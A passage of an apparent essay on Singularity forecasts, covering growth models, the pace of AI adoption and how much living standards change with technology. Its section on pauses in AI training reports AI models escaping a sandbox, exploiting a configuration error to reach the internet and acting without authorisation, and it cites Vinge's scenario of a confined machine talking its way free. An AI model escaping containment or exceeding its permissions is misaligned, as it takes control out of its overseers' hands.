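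In his talk, Jones says that AI will change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He believes growth could explode, "but slowly". Of the four claims that sceptics tend to mix up, his model supports a slower transformation. It supports a lower ceiling only if people keep doing some essential tasks forever.

### Coey's objections to the model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds the model reasonable as a study of the past. But he points out that an economist ten years ago would have recognized its basic parts, and that nothing in it is specific to AI. He doubts that it will change an AI optimist's mind and suggests five ways to update it.

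In the model, each new idea improves machines at every task. Coey expects companies to aim their research at the bottlenecks instead, because that is where the most money is. Jones agrees that fixing bottlenecks earns high returns. But that incentive has existed for as long as the bottlenecks have, and so far it hasn't been enough to remove them. Rich countries have spent a growing share of their income on health care for decades, even though anyone who could halve the staff a hospital needs would have become very rich.

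The model also doesn't separate ideas about AI from other ideas, so it can't represent recursive self-improvement. Adding self-improvement would certainly speed up growth, but how much depends on whether better AI can do more kinds of work. An AI that became a million times better only at programming would add little to output, for the same reason that infinite software would add little.

Coey also doubts that the numbers Jones and Tonetti take from the past will stay the same. AI may help researchers find and combine earlier work, and choose better experiments. In the model, the exponent that governs how quickly ideas get harder to find is −2. If AI raised it to −1.5, Φ in the slow case would rise from 0.95 to about 1.14, and growth would explode instead of levelling off. But growth starts at only 2%, so a rough formula in the paper puts the explosion more than 300 years away, and the change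 would have little effect on the model's results for this century.

His fourth suggestion is to add digital workers, AI systems that a company can copy by buying more computers. Human labour limits growth most in the model because it increases so slowly, while digital labour could increase as fast as investment allowed. This seems right for work done at a screen, but digital workers would not help with tasks that must be done by hand.

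Finally, each task in the model is done by either a person or a machine, so better machines never make people better at their own tasks. Coey thinks people often use AI as a partner. A nurse who does a ward round with an AI assistant might look after more patients without handing any part of the round to a machine. People would then improve faster than the 0.5% a year that Jones and Tonetti chose by introspection. If some tasks must always stay with people, the rate at which people improve at them sets the long-run growth rate, so a rise from 0.5% to 2% would be enough to keep growth at its present pace forever.

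Coey concedes that suggesting extensions is much easier than building models with them. Until someone builds those models, his objections show that the slow case could be too slow, but not by how much.

### McCluskey and general-purpose robots

In a July 2026 post on his blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios. He thinks they disagree almost entirely about when machines will be able to do general physical work, and he believes that putting his assumptions into Jones's model would produce his forecast.

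Jones and Tonetti extend a trend in which machines take over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year, so some tasks stay unautomated for a long time. McCluskey argues that AI broke this trend about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to others. The change hardly shows in the paper's data, which end between 2017 and 2023. He points instead to METR's chart, which shows a steep rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that physical tasks will follow the same pattern. Jones and Tonetti mention some jobs that people seem likely to keep for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey expects that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that the economy needs in order to grow.

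The next table shows how much this matters. It starts from the 19% of tasks that Jones and Tonetti estimate people still did in 2023, and it holds the pace constant.

| Remaining tasks that machines take over each year | Years until people do only 1% of tasks |
|---|---|
| 1.7% (private business since 1950) | 172 |
| 4% (roughly the computer industry) | 72 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 20% | 13 |
| 34% | 7 |

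For people's share of tasks to fall to 1% by 2030, machines would have to take over about a third of the remaining tasks every year, twenty times the historical share. McCluskey's claim is about what machines will be able to do, and employers might take longer to use them, but such a rapid gain in ability would still be an enormous break with the past.

His argument depends on robots. He thinks their software now learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more data and computing power, and that the remaining hardware problems are fairly ordinary engineering. He cites two projects in which robots learned delicate handling from examples, and he expects robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person around the end of the decade. By his reading, Jones's slow case doesn't include such robots until the 2040s or later.

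The evidence about robots is much thinner than the evidence about software. METR's chart is based mostly on computer work, which an AI can easily practise millions of times. Demonstrations of skilled robots don't show that a robot can work a full shift in an unfamiliar house. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after robot vehicles raced across a desert in 2005. McCluskey could answer that driving was a single skill that took a lot of work to teach, and that a system with general skills won't need twenty years to learn each new job. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown it with robots.

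Growth also depends on how fast factories can build robots. If they made a million general-purpose robots in 2030 and doubled production every year, the world would have about 2 billion by the end of 2040, more than half as many as there are workers today. If production grew by 40% a year, which would still be very fast for a heavy manufactured product, there would be about 100 million. Growth of 30% by 2040 seems to require production to come close to doubling every year, unless one robot can replace many people.

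### When machines can do everything

McCluskey is clearly right that if machines can do every task, the elasticity of substitution between human and machine work (σ) stops mattering, because no human task is left to limit output. The workforce then grows as fast as factories can build it, as Hanson argued about the end of the industrial era. Jones and Tonetti's model gives the same result. When machines do everything, output depends only on the stock of machines and how good they are, and growth explodes.

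Solving a bottleneck in robotics or medicine takes experiments and factories as well as engineers. Some people expect automated AI engineers to solve every remaining bottleneck to automating everything else, a claim quoted in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025). They might, but the claim assumes that the experiments can be run and the factories built quickly.

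Some weak links would remain even without human labour. The model's only inputs are capital and labour, but production also needs land, energy and raw materials. Conversable Economist notes that AI won't create more land or natural resources. McCluskey also expects limits on growth after 2030, mostly from things like energy.

Suppose land and natural resources earn a tenth of all income, their supply is fixed, and everything else becomes free. Output would then rise at most tenfold if σ is 0.5, and only 2.7-fold if it is 0.3. At 30% a year, a tenfold rise takes about nine years, so there would still be room for a period of explosive growth before output reached that limit. Fixed supply is a harsh assumption, because better technology opens up new energy sources and produces the same harvest on less land. Still, output in an economy without human workers could stop growing well short of the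 infinite level in the simulations.

People may also prefer to have other people do some things. McCluskey allows that machines may never take over sport or the care of dementia patients, but replies that industry can expand anyway. This is a fair claim about factories. But if material goods were nearly free, people would spend most of their income on whatever stayed scarce, as they do when σ is below 1. A thousandfold rise in factory output would then add little to the value of what people buy.

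### The assumption that decides the matter

For the next few decades, the size of the change depends mostly on how soon machines can do the physical work that people still do. In the table of free tasks, with σ at 0.3 and all displaced workers moving to the remaining tasks, automating tasks that account for half of income raises output to 2.7 times its old level. Automating 85% raises it to 15 times, and automating 99% raises it to 720 times. Going from 85% to 99% therefore multiplies output by almost fifty, while raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 at the 85% mark only triples it.

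People who agree about what AI can do on a computer can therefore disagree widely about growth. In 2026 AI is quickly taking on tasks that need only a computer. If robots can do physical tasks within about five years, as McCluskey expects, they will speed up the remaining slow tasks before those tasks can limit growth for long. If robots take until the 2050s, output will stay at the levels in the upper rows of the table for decades, with free cognitive work making people somewhat richer and electricians more expensive to hire.

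## How fast institutions and people take up new technology

A machine that can do a job has little effect on society until people use it for that job. Hospitals, firms, courts and households decide separately whether to use it, and many take years. If adoption is always slow, people will experience even a very capable AI as a gradual change. Forecasters of a Singularity reply that AI will spread faster than earlier inventions, or that it can transform the world before most people have adopted it.

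### Four stages at four speeds

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect a transformation, but over decades. They distinguish invention (new methods, such as language models), innovation (products that use the methods), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the spread of use through society, with any changes in organisation and law it requires).

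In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) illustrates the stages with programming. Language models are the method, and coding agents are the product. Early adopters began by letting the agents write code with little direction, and have since learned more disciplined ways of working. In the last stage, which he calls adaptation, organisations rebuild themselves around the technology. For example, firms might write software for each team instead of buying one program that everybody uses, and might no longer need software companies. He thinks this stage takes decades and has hardly started, even in programming.

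A sudden advance in the first stage therefore reaches daily life slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's sympathy for their view. The rapid progress of 2026 thus does not count against their view, and only evidence about adoption can show whether it is right.

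Institutions and people adopt new technology most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor collected about 50 uses of software that predicts how a person will behave or fare to make a decision about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. One reason is that complex models fail in ways their makers don't foresee. The medical-records company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting the disease from the treatment.

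Learning is also slower when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than twenty years of practice because developers couldn't let them learn by crashing millions of times.

Narayanan's team at Princeton measures reliability separately from capability. An AI agent that scores 70% on a test might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, so that a firm can hand those tasks over, or it might fail at any task three times in ten, so that somebody has to check everything. According to Narayanan, accuracy rose sharply among models released over roughly two years, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points.

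### Why factories took forty years

People who expect a smaller change take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David. In "The Dynamo and the Computer" (1990), David asked why computers had done so little for productivity, and compared them with electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. The large gains in factory productivity came in the 1920s.

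In a steam-powered factory, one big engine turned overhead shafts, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Engineers had to arrange the machines around the shafts, and often built several storeys high to keep the shafts short. The first owners to switch to electricity usually replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, which saved little. The main gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Engineers could then place machines in the order the work passed through them, build on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others. David estimated that this change could explain about half of the speed-up in factory productivity growth in the 1920s.

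Much of the delay in electrifying factories came from the buildings, because an owner whose steam factory still worked had little reason to pull it down. If factories last forty years and owners replace them only when they wear out, half still run on steam after twenty years, even if every new one is electric.

AI also requires firms to reorganise. A firm that puts an AI agent into an existing job without changing the rest of the office is much like the factory owner who swapped one engine for another. Old buildings are less of an obstacle this time, because most office workers already have a computer and a firm can rewrite a procedure faster than it can rebuild a factory. Factories also had to wait for power stations and cables, while anyone with a phone can try a new AI model on the day it comes out.

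In one respect, AI may be harder to adopt than electric motors were. A factory owner could redesign the plant without asking many people, but a hospital that wants to reorganise around AI needs doctors, insurers, regulators and patients to cooperate. So the history of electrification is good evidence that reorganisation can be the slow part of adoption, but it gives no particular reason to expect AI to take forty years too.

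### Licences, liability and trust

The law slows adoption partly by assigning liability for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide lists malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation among the things that stop doctors from handing their decisions to a chatbot. A doctor who follows bad advice from a machine risks a lawsuit, and gains little personally when the advice is good. Many countries also allow only licensed people to prescribe drugs or represent a client in court, so a licensed person still has to sign work that AI prepares.

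Caution doesn't always slow adoption in the end. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving car companies and find that the careful ones did better. Waymo expanded conservatively and leads on safety. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind.

Some customers want to deal with a person. Push-button lifts existed by about 1900, but many American office buildings kept human operators until after the Second World War. People can also distrust a machine that performs better than they do. In "Algorithm Aversion" (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when they expected a doctor to do it, and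 about 26% when they expected a computer.

Other experiments found the opposite. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported in "Algorithm Appreciation" (2019) that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Distrust seems to depend on the task and on what people have just seen the machine do. It probably slows adoption less than the law does, since anyone who finds a machine useful can start using it before others trust it.

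### What the forecasters answer

Kurzweil addressed the objection in a section of *The Singularity Is Near* called "The Unbearable Slowness of Social Institutions". His usual answer to such obstacles is that progress flows around them, as a stream flows around stones. This happened with stem cells. American restrictions on embryo research gave scientists a reason to look for another source, and in 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into stem cells. But treatments made from these cells still had to go through clinical trials. Researchers can get around a rule against one method far more easily than a rule that every product needs approval.

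The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects recursive self-improvement within two to ten years, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The paper argues that they look at the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to choose a system. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The results probably differ so much because the surveys asked different doctors different questions.

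The boldest users of a new technology set the pace for others when customers can switch to them. If one software firm uses AI to halve its prices, its rivals have to follow or lose business. But a drug company can't take its application to a faster regulator in the same country, and a builder can't get planning permission from a rival council. Competition therefore puts much more pressure to adopt AI on private firms than on courts, regulators and public services.

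AI Futures Project also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the twenty years spent developing self-driving cars may only reflect how much data AI used to need. This is a fair point about learning, but proving that a car is safe also takes data. Roughly one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. However quickly its software had learned, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no more deadly than human drivers.

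The group's larger claim is that wide adoption matters less than adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules and are good at using AI, so they could build superintelligence before most of the economy has adopted AI. They could then use it to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. *AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) criticises forecasts in which AI dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress. Some red tape is pointless, but a planning rule often exists because neighbours object to a building, and giving the developer a more intelligent adviser won't necessarily reduce their objections.

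Scott Alexander, quoted in Kling (2026), *AI links, 6/21/2026*, argues that capable AI can do the work of adoption itself. He says computers were hard to adopt because a company needed an IT department, security experts and specialist software. Artificial general intelligence could do all of that work, so a company would only have to sign a contract. Kling doubts that the skills of the best AI users will spread soon, but by Alexander's argument, customers might not need them.

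Alexander's argument weakens the comparison with electricity, since a motor couldn't design the factory around it. AI could clean up a firm's records, connect its systems, rewrite its procedures and train its staff. It could also work out some of the unwritten knowledge that every organisation depends on by watching what people do. Other people would still have to approve licences and agree to contracts, so waiting for their consent would become a larger share of the delay.

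An AI might also act without waiting for consent. Vinge argued that confining a superhuman machine was impractical because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers could eventually come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. AI agents have already acted without permission on a small scale. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. So far, this has made the company more cautious about its own models.

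If people lost control of an AI, their slowness to adopt it would no longer limit what it did. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people can and should keep control, but this is partly a recommendation, which people may not follow. They acknowledge that their theory is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement succeeds. They still expect the main obstacles to remain, because an AI can't remove clinical trials, laws or habits by redesigning itself.

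Even if they are right about the pace, the final change could be as large as Kurzweil expects. They don't predict what follows the world of advanced AI they describe, and they compare trying to do so to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution trying to predict computers. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that a slow change can still differ in kind from any that earlier technologies brought.

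### Adoption in 2026

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about 15% of the world's population. That figure counts everyone who used it at least once that week, whether they asked for one recipe or worked with it all day. Narayanan and Kapoor warn against treating access to a technology as use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered slower "thinking" models, less than 1% of its users chose them on any given day. Their original essay cites an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

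They were less convincing about the number of users. In 2025 they pointed out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but had only about 200 million a year later. They took this as a sign that ChatGPT had run out of curious early adopters, but its number of users has since grown sixfold.

Firms are moving more slowly. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in August 2026, reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, as measured by the same Census Bureau question. If the share kept rising by half a percentage point a month, it would reach 50% in a little under five years and 90% in about eleven. If it followed an S-curve, it would reach 50% in about three and a half years and 90% in about nine. Both projections are based on only two figures, and a firm that answers yes may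 use AI for very little.

Large companies are ahead in adopting AI. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, the consultancy McKinsey found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure includes firms with very small effects, and it doesn't show whether firms that already reported a gain are now gaining more.

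Programming offers the clearest comparison between the use of AI and its results. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

Narayanan estimates that coding and debugging make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build, testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and maintaining it. If that third becomes 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase) and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes 27% faster, which is close to the rise in releases. The match is partly luck, because the 180% is an upper figure and measures activity instead of speed. But it suggests that the weak links in software have moved from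 writing code to the work around it.

This evidence fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account but doesn't rule out a much faster change, because profits and new ways of working would come after the first wave of use even if the whole process took only ten years. The Census figures will be a better test over the next few years, especially if firms begin adopting AI much faster as it gets better at installing itself.

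### Whether competition defeats a pause

People can also try to slow AI down on purpose, but Vinge thought they would fail. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was deeply afraid of it. He argued that all advances in automation bring such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

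Fisher and Severini point out that the belief that somebody is bound to build superhuman AI creates some of the pressure to build it, because it gives a company a reason to be first. The same logic appears inside the industry. In *Import AI 458*, Clark (2026) thinks that slowing down would probably be good but notes that there is no coordinated global slowdown, and his company, Anthropic, keeps building.

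Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August 2026 that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*, the company stopped training models for release for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

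A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. On 28 September Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the public release planned for October of GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The second pause was short. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October but announced this only on the 23rd. The company had barred internet access during training, had teams of AI agents try to break out, and fixed the flaws they found. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation has verified the fixes.

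OpenAI's decisions count against the strongest version of Vinge's claim, because the company paused voluntarily and gave up a release despite having close rivals. But the September pause lasted at most eleven days, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 during it. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to pause, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. Vinge's claim was about laws and customs that forbid the technology altogether, and no major government has tried such a ban.

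Narayanan and Kapoor give historical examples that count against Vinge's argument. Companies in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and aviation once competed by cutting corners on safety, and this ended when regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. These examples show that a government can control a race among companies it regulates, but they are less relevant to a race between countries, where Vinge's argument is strongest.

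A single pause in training mostly delays the change. Even if OpenAI had lost a full month with each pause, a singularity forecast of 2045 would hardly move. A pause also has little effect on users who haven't yet adopted last year's models, because adoption was already the slower step for them.

Repeated pauses would do more. Suppose that AI capability doubles every four months of work, and companies stop for one month after every three. Over ten years, capability would double 22.5 times instead of 30 and end up about 1/180 as high. It would still reach any given level, but take a third longer. The transformation would be slower, but smaller only if the pauses became permanent or people never allowed some uses.

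In 1973 President Nixon's administration expected the United States to have about 1,000 nuclear reactors by 2000, but the country had 104. Safety rules, public opposition, rising construction costs and slower growth in demand for electricity all contributed. But Americans could burn coal and gas instead, and no other country gained a decisive advantage by building more reactors. If AI gives the countries that use it the advantage Vinge expected, restraint in using it will be much harder to maintain.

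## How much daily life changes when technology advances

People can adopt a new technology completely and still live much as they did before. In rich countries, many measures of ordinary life changed little during the decades when computing power grew fastest. Forecasts of a Singularity, however, mostly assume that fast technical progress brings large social change.

### Nordmann and his grandmother

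In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of science born in 1956, tests the assumption that technological progress is accelerating by comparing his lifetime with his grandmother's. She lived from the 1880s to the 1960s and saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aircraft, television, most vaccines and all antibiotics. In 1924 she was one of the first people in her neighbourhood to own a car. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her life. Nordmann thinks that he has seen less progress than she did, and that most of it was in computing. He concedes that the birth-control pill mattered as much as computing, but says it isn't developing at an accelerating rate.

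He is partly wrong about medicine. He claims that deaths from cancer and stroke continue "practically unabated", but the age-adjusted American death rate from stroke fell by about three-quarters between the 1950s and 2008.

One reader answered him with a list of more than a hundred changes since about 1957, including container shipping, pacemakers and cheap air travel. Most of the other entries are ways of handling information, and some overlap, such as eight-track tapes, cassettes, CDs and MP3 players, which all play music. Both lists have the same weakness as Kurzweil's milestones, because their contents depend on what the compiler considers important.

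### Living standards since 1900

The economist Robert Gordon made a similar case with statistics in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016). He argues that the century from 1870 to 1970 was special because its greatest inventions could happen only once. A house gets running water only once, for example, and the change is enormous. Gordon quotes a calculation from 1886 that a typical housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles and carried 36 tons of water each year.

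The table gives approximate American figures for the kinds of change he discusses.

| | 1900 | 1960 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth (years) | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| Deaths before age five, per 1,000 births | 240 | 30 | 6.5 |
| Factory working week (hours) | 59 | 40 | 41 |
| Fastest ordinary passenger travel (miles per hour) | 60 (train) | 550 (jet) | 550 (jet) |

By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar rose about 300,000-fold between 1910 and 1960, and about ten trillion-fold between 1960 and 2019. But three of the four measures in the table barely changed in the later period or changed much less than in the earlier one.

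Child mortality is harder to judge. It fell by 88% in the earlier period and by 78% in the later one, so proportional progress hardly slowed. But the earlier fall saved 210 children in every thousand, and the later one about 23. New technology can't add much once a problem is nearly solved. Even an AI that prevented every remaining death in early childhood would save fewer than seven American children in a thousand. Ageing still kills most people, though, so a treatment for it could change life expectancy more than anything in the table.

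The slowdown is also specific to rich countries. In South Korea, life expectancy rose from about 55 in 1960 to 83 in 2019. A Korean born in the same year as Nordmann has probably seen more change than his grandmother did. Much of that change came from sewers, vaccines, factories and other things that richer countries already had.

Housework shows that inventions and social change can happen at quite different times. Valerie Ramey (2009) estimated that American women of working age did about six hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, although running water, electricity and washing machines had spread in between. Machines had made the work far lighter, but families used much of the time and effort saved to keep cleaner homes and clothes. She estimated that women's housework fell by another twelve hours a week between 1965 and 2005, as more women took paid jobs and men did more at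 home. By her estimates, men did thirteen hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900.

A cheap invention can also change society more than an impressive one. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz (2002) argued that the contraceptive pill helped women start long professional training by letting them delay marriage and children. Women made up 10% of first-year law students in 1970 and 36% in 1980, though new laws against discrimination also contributed to the increase. Even so, the pill, which regulators approved in 1960, probably changed family life more over the next twenty years than the computers of the time did.

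### Gains that the statistics miss

Economists who are more optimistic about computing reply that standard statistics leave out much of its benefit to people. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, counts goods mostly at the price people pay, and many digital goods are free. If people switch from paid text messages to WhatsApp, GDP can fall even though they are better off.

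In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the missing value. They asked a representative sample of American internet users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for money. Some choices had real consequences, so people had a reason to answer honestly. Varying the sum showed how many people would give up Facebook at each price, and so what it was worth to them. Including Facebook's value would have added between 0.05 and 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth from 2004 to 2017. The researchers estimated the gain from better smartphones at about 0.63 points a year, based on a lottery in a Dutch university laboratory that measured what people would pay for phone cameras.

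Together these gains, which the statistics omit, come to about 0.7 points a year, or 7% over a decade. By Gordon's figures, American output per hour grew by 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.6% from 1970 to 2014, so an extra 0.7 points would close more than half the gap. But the comparison is fair only if the statistics missed no similar gains in the earlier period, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have no estimates of what radio and television were worth when those were new.

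A study of old Sears catalogues suggests that the earlier omissions were larger. Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026) reports that Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink used language models to extract product details from 5.1 million listings between 1900 and 1990. They then estimated how much of each price rise reflected a better product. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) gives their example of a $5.98 dress, which was plaid gingham in 1922 and ornate silk in 1928. Official price indexes imply that Americans' consumption of goods rose 10.3-fold over the ninety years, or 2.6% a year. The new index implies a 39-fold rise, or 4.2% a year. The correction is largest before the Second World War, so it makes the gains in Nordmann's grandmother's lifetime look even larger. It covers only goods, not services such as medicine.

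Longer lives are the most valuable thing that GDP leaves out. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006) values them by what people are willing to pay for a lower risk of death, and finds that the rise in American life expectancy over the twentieth century was worth more than $1.2 million per person. The gains from 1970 to 2000 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly half of average annual GDP. This weakens Gordon's case for pessimism about the period after 1970, although the gains came largely from fewer deaths from heart disease, and computers played only a small part in that.

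Measurement errors of this size are too small to hide a Singularity. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) calls it unlikely that statisticians could miss growth of 30% a year, even if many of the products of AI are free.

### Measuring progress by the value of life

In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) propose a measure that needs no list of goods and no correction for inflation. It uses the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from the extra pay people want for dangerous work. If workers will give up $100 a year to lower their risk of death by one in 100,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million.

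People may pay more for safety because their lives have become better, or because they are richer and miss the money less. To separate these reasons, Trammell and Jones write the value of a statistical life as

VSL = W / m

where W is the benefit a person expects from the rest of their life, and m is the benefit of one more dollar. Interest rates give an estimate of how fast m falls. Someone who saves a dollar at 5% interest, and who discounts the future by 1% a year, must expect a dollar to be worth about 4% less to them next year. The growth rate of W is therefore

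growth of W = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

For the United States from 1940 to 2024, this gives 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year. At that rate, the benefit of being alive rose about sevenfold, or about fivefold with a different series for the value of life. The usual method, which puts consumption into a fixed formula for well-being, gives only a doubling.

This result supports the view that technology has improved life much more than GDP implies, but the improvement came before computers were common. Growth was 10.1% a year in the 1940s, 7.4% in the 1960s and −0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024. Taken literally, the last figure means that life was worth about a fifth less in 2024 than in 1980, which is hard to believe. The 1980 and 2024 estimates use different methods of valuing life, and Trammell's *Utility Growth and the VSL* warns against comparing them.

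The total is also uncertain, so for now the idea behind the measure is more convincing than the estimates. If the right interest rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, Trammell and Jones find that the benefit of being alive has fallen by more than half since 1940. Trammell also lists other explanations for the apparent rise, including that people may fear death more because fewer of them believe in heaven.

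Trammell and Jones assume a limit to how much anyone can enjoy a given good. An infinite supply of apples doesn't make a day infinitely good. Nathan Rothschild, one of the richest men in the world, died of an infection in 1836. No quantity of the goods then on sale could have saved him, because he needed an antibiotic and nobody had invented one. On this view, AI will improve people's lives mainly by inventing new goods, and much less by making existing ones cheaper.

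Richer people may also choose slower change. Jones (2016) shows in *Life and Growth* that the value people put on life can rise faster than their consumption, so a rich society may prefer safety to faster growth. More of AI's benefits would then go into medicine, and voters would have a reason to restrict its riskier uses.

### What stays scarce

Some things remain scarce however much an economy produces. The economist Fred Hirsch called them positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Only a tenth of people can be in the richest tenth, and only one house can have the best view in town. If everyone's income rises tenfold, buyers bid up the price of the house and the same family probably gets it. In a 1998 survey by Sara Solnick and David Hemenway, about half of the respondents preferred to earn half as much if it meant earning more than other people. Far fewer felt this way about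 holidays, so rank matters more for some goods than for others. People can also create new ways to gain status, and someone with an ordinary income can be the best chess player in the village.

Time is also in fixed supply. A person awake for sixteen hours a day has 5,840 waking hours a year, whether AI makes a hundred good films that year or a million. Cheaper films give viewers better choices for how to spend those hours.

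Economic growth can match a forecast while daily life changes less than predicted. In 1930, John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in rich countries would rise between fourfold and eightfold by 2030, and that people would work about fifteen hours a week. American income per person is now roughly seven times what it was in 1930, but a full-time job still takes about forty hours a week. Competition for positional goods may be part of the reason, since a person who works less falls behind neighbours who don't.

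People also keep customs for reasons that have little to do with efficiency. Jones suggests that in a very rich world they may choose to value art, music and sport that involve other people. The survival of customs through electrification is some evidence, but not proof, that they will last, because customs can change. The number of children per woman, for example, has fallen since the 1960s.

### Stent's golden age

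The molecular biologist Gunther Stent expected abundance to end progress. In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), he argued that progress depends on people with a strong drive to master the world, and that hardship produces this drive. As progress makes life more secure, he argued, children grow up without the drive and progress slows. His model was Polynesia, where he thought the descendants of daring navigators had turned to pleasure because life on the islands was easy. He saw the hippies of the 1960s as the beginning of the same change in the West. He also thought that the sciences and arts were running out of important things to do.

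He believed that the great days of his own field, molecular biology, were over, but within four years biologists had learned to splice genes. His theory of motivation hasn't held up well either, since rich countries now employ far more researchers than they did in 1969.

Vinge cited Stent when he wrote of technical riches "never properly absorbed", and noted that Stent had named intelligence beyond the human level as something that would overturn his forecast. Stent argued that a comfortable childhood weakens people's drive, which doesn't apply to machines.

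In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) develops a scenario he had raised in the 1998 debate, in which programmers never learn to manage complexity. Large software projects fail spectacularly, and demand for new chips dries up. People have superb entertainment, but also huge databases that nobody can use properly. By 2040, ageing technology enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is. In the best long-term version, which Vinge compared to Stent's, the population declines peacefully and everyone has a high standard of living. He considered repeated collapse and recovery much more plausible than this golden age, and still thought the Singularity was the most likely non-catastrophic outcome.

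The cause Vinge proposed looks wrong in 2026, when AI writes much of the software at the leading laboratories and chip makers can't keep up with demand. But people could still fail to absorb what the technology produces. Vinge's talk quotes "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people are failing to make grows exponentially. Mathematicians already face a similar problem with OpenAI's manuscripts, although in that case a machine has had the insight and people don't yet understand it.

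### If people themselves change

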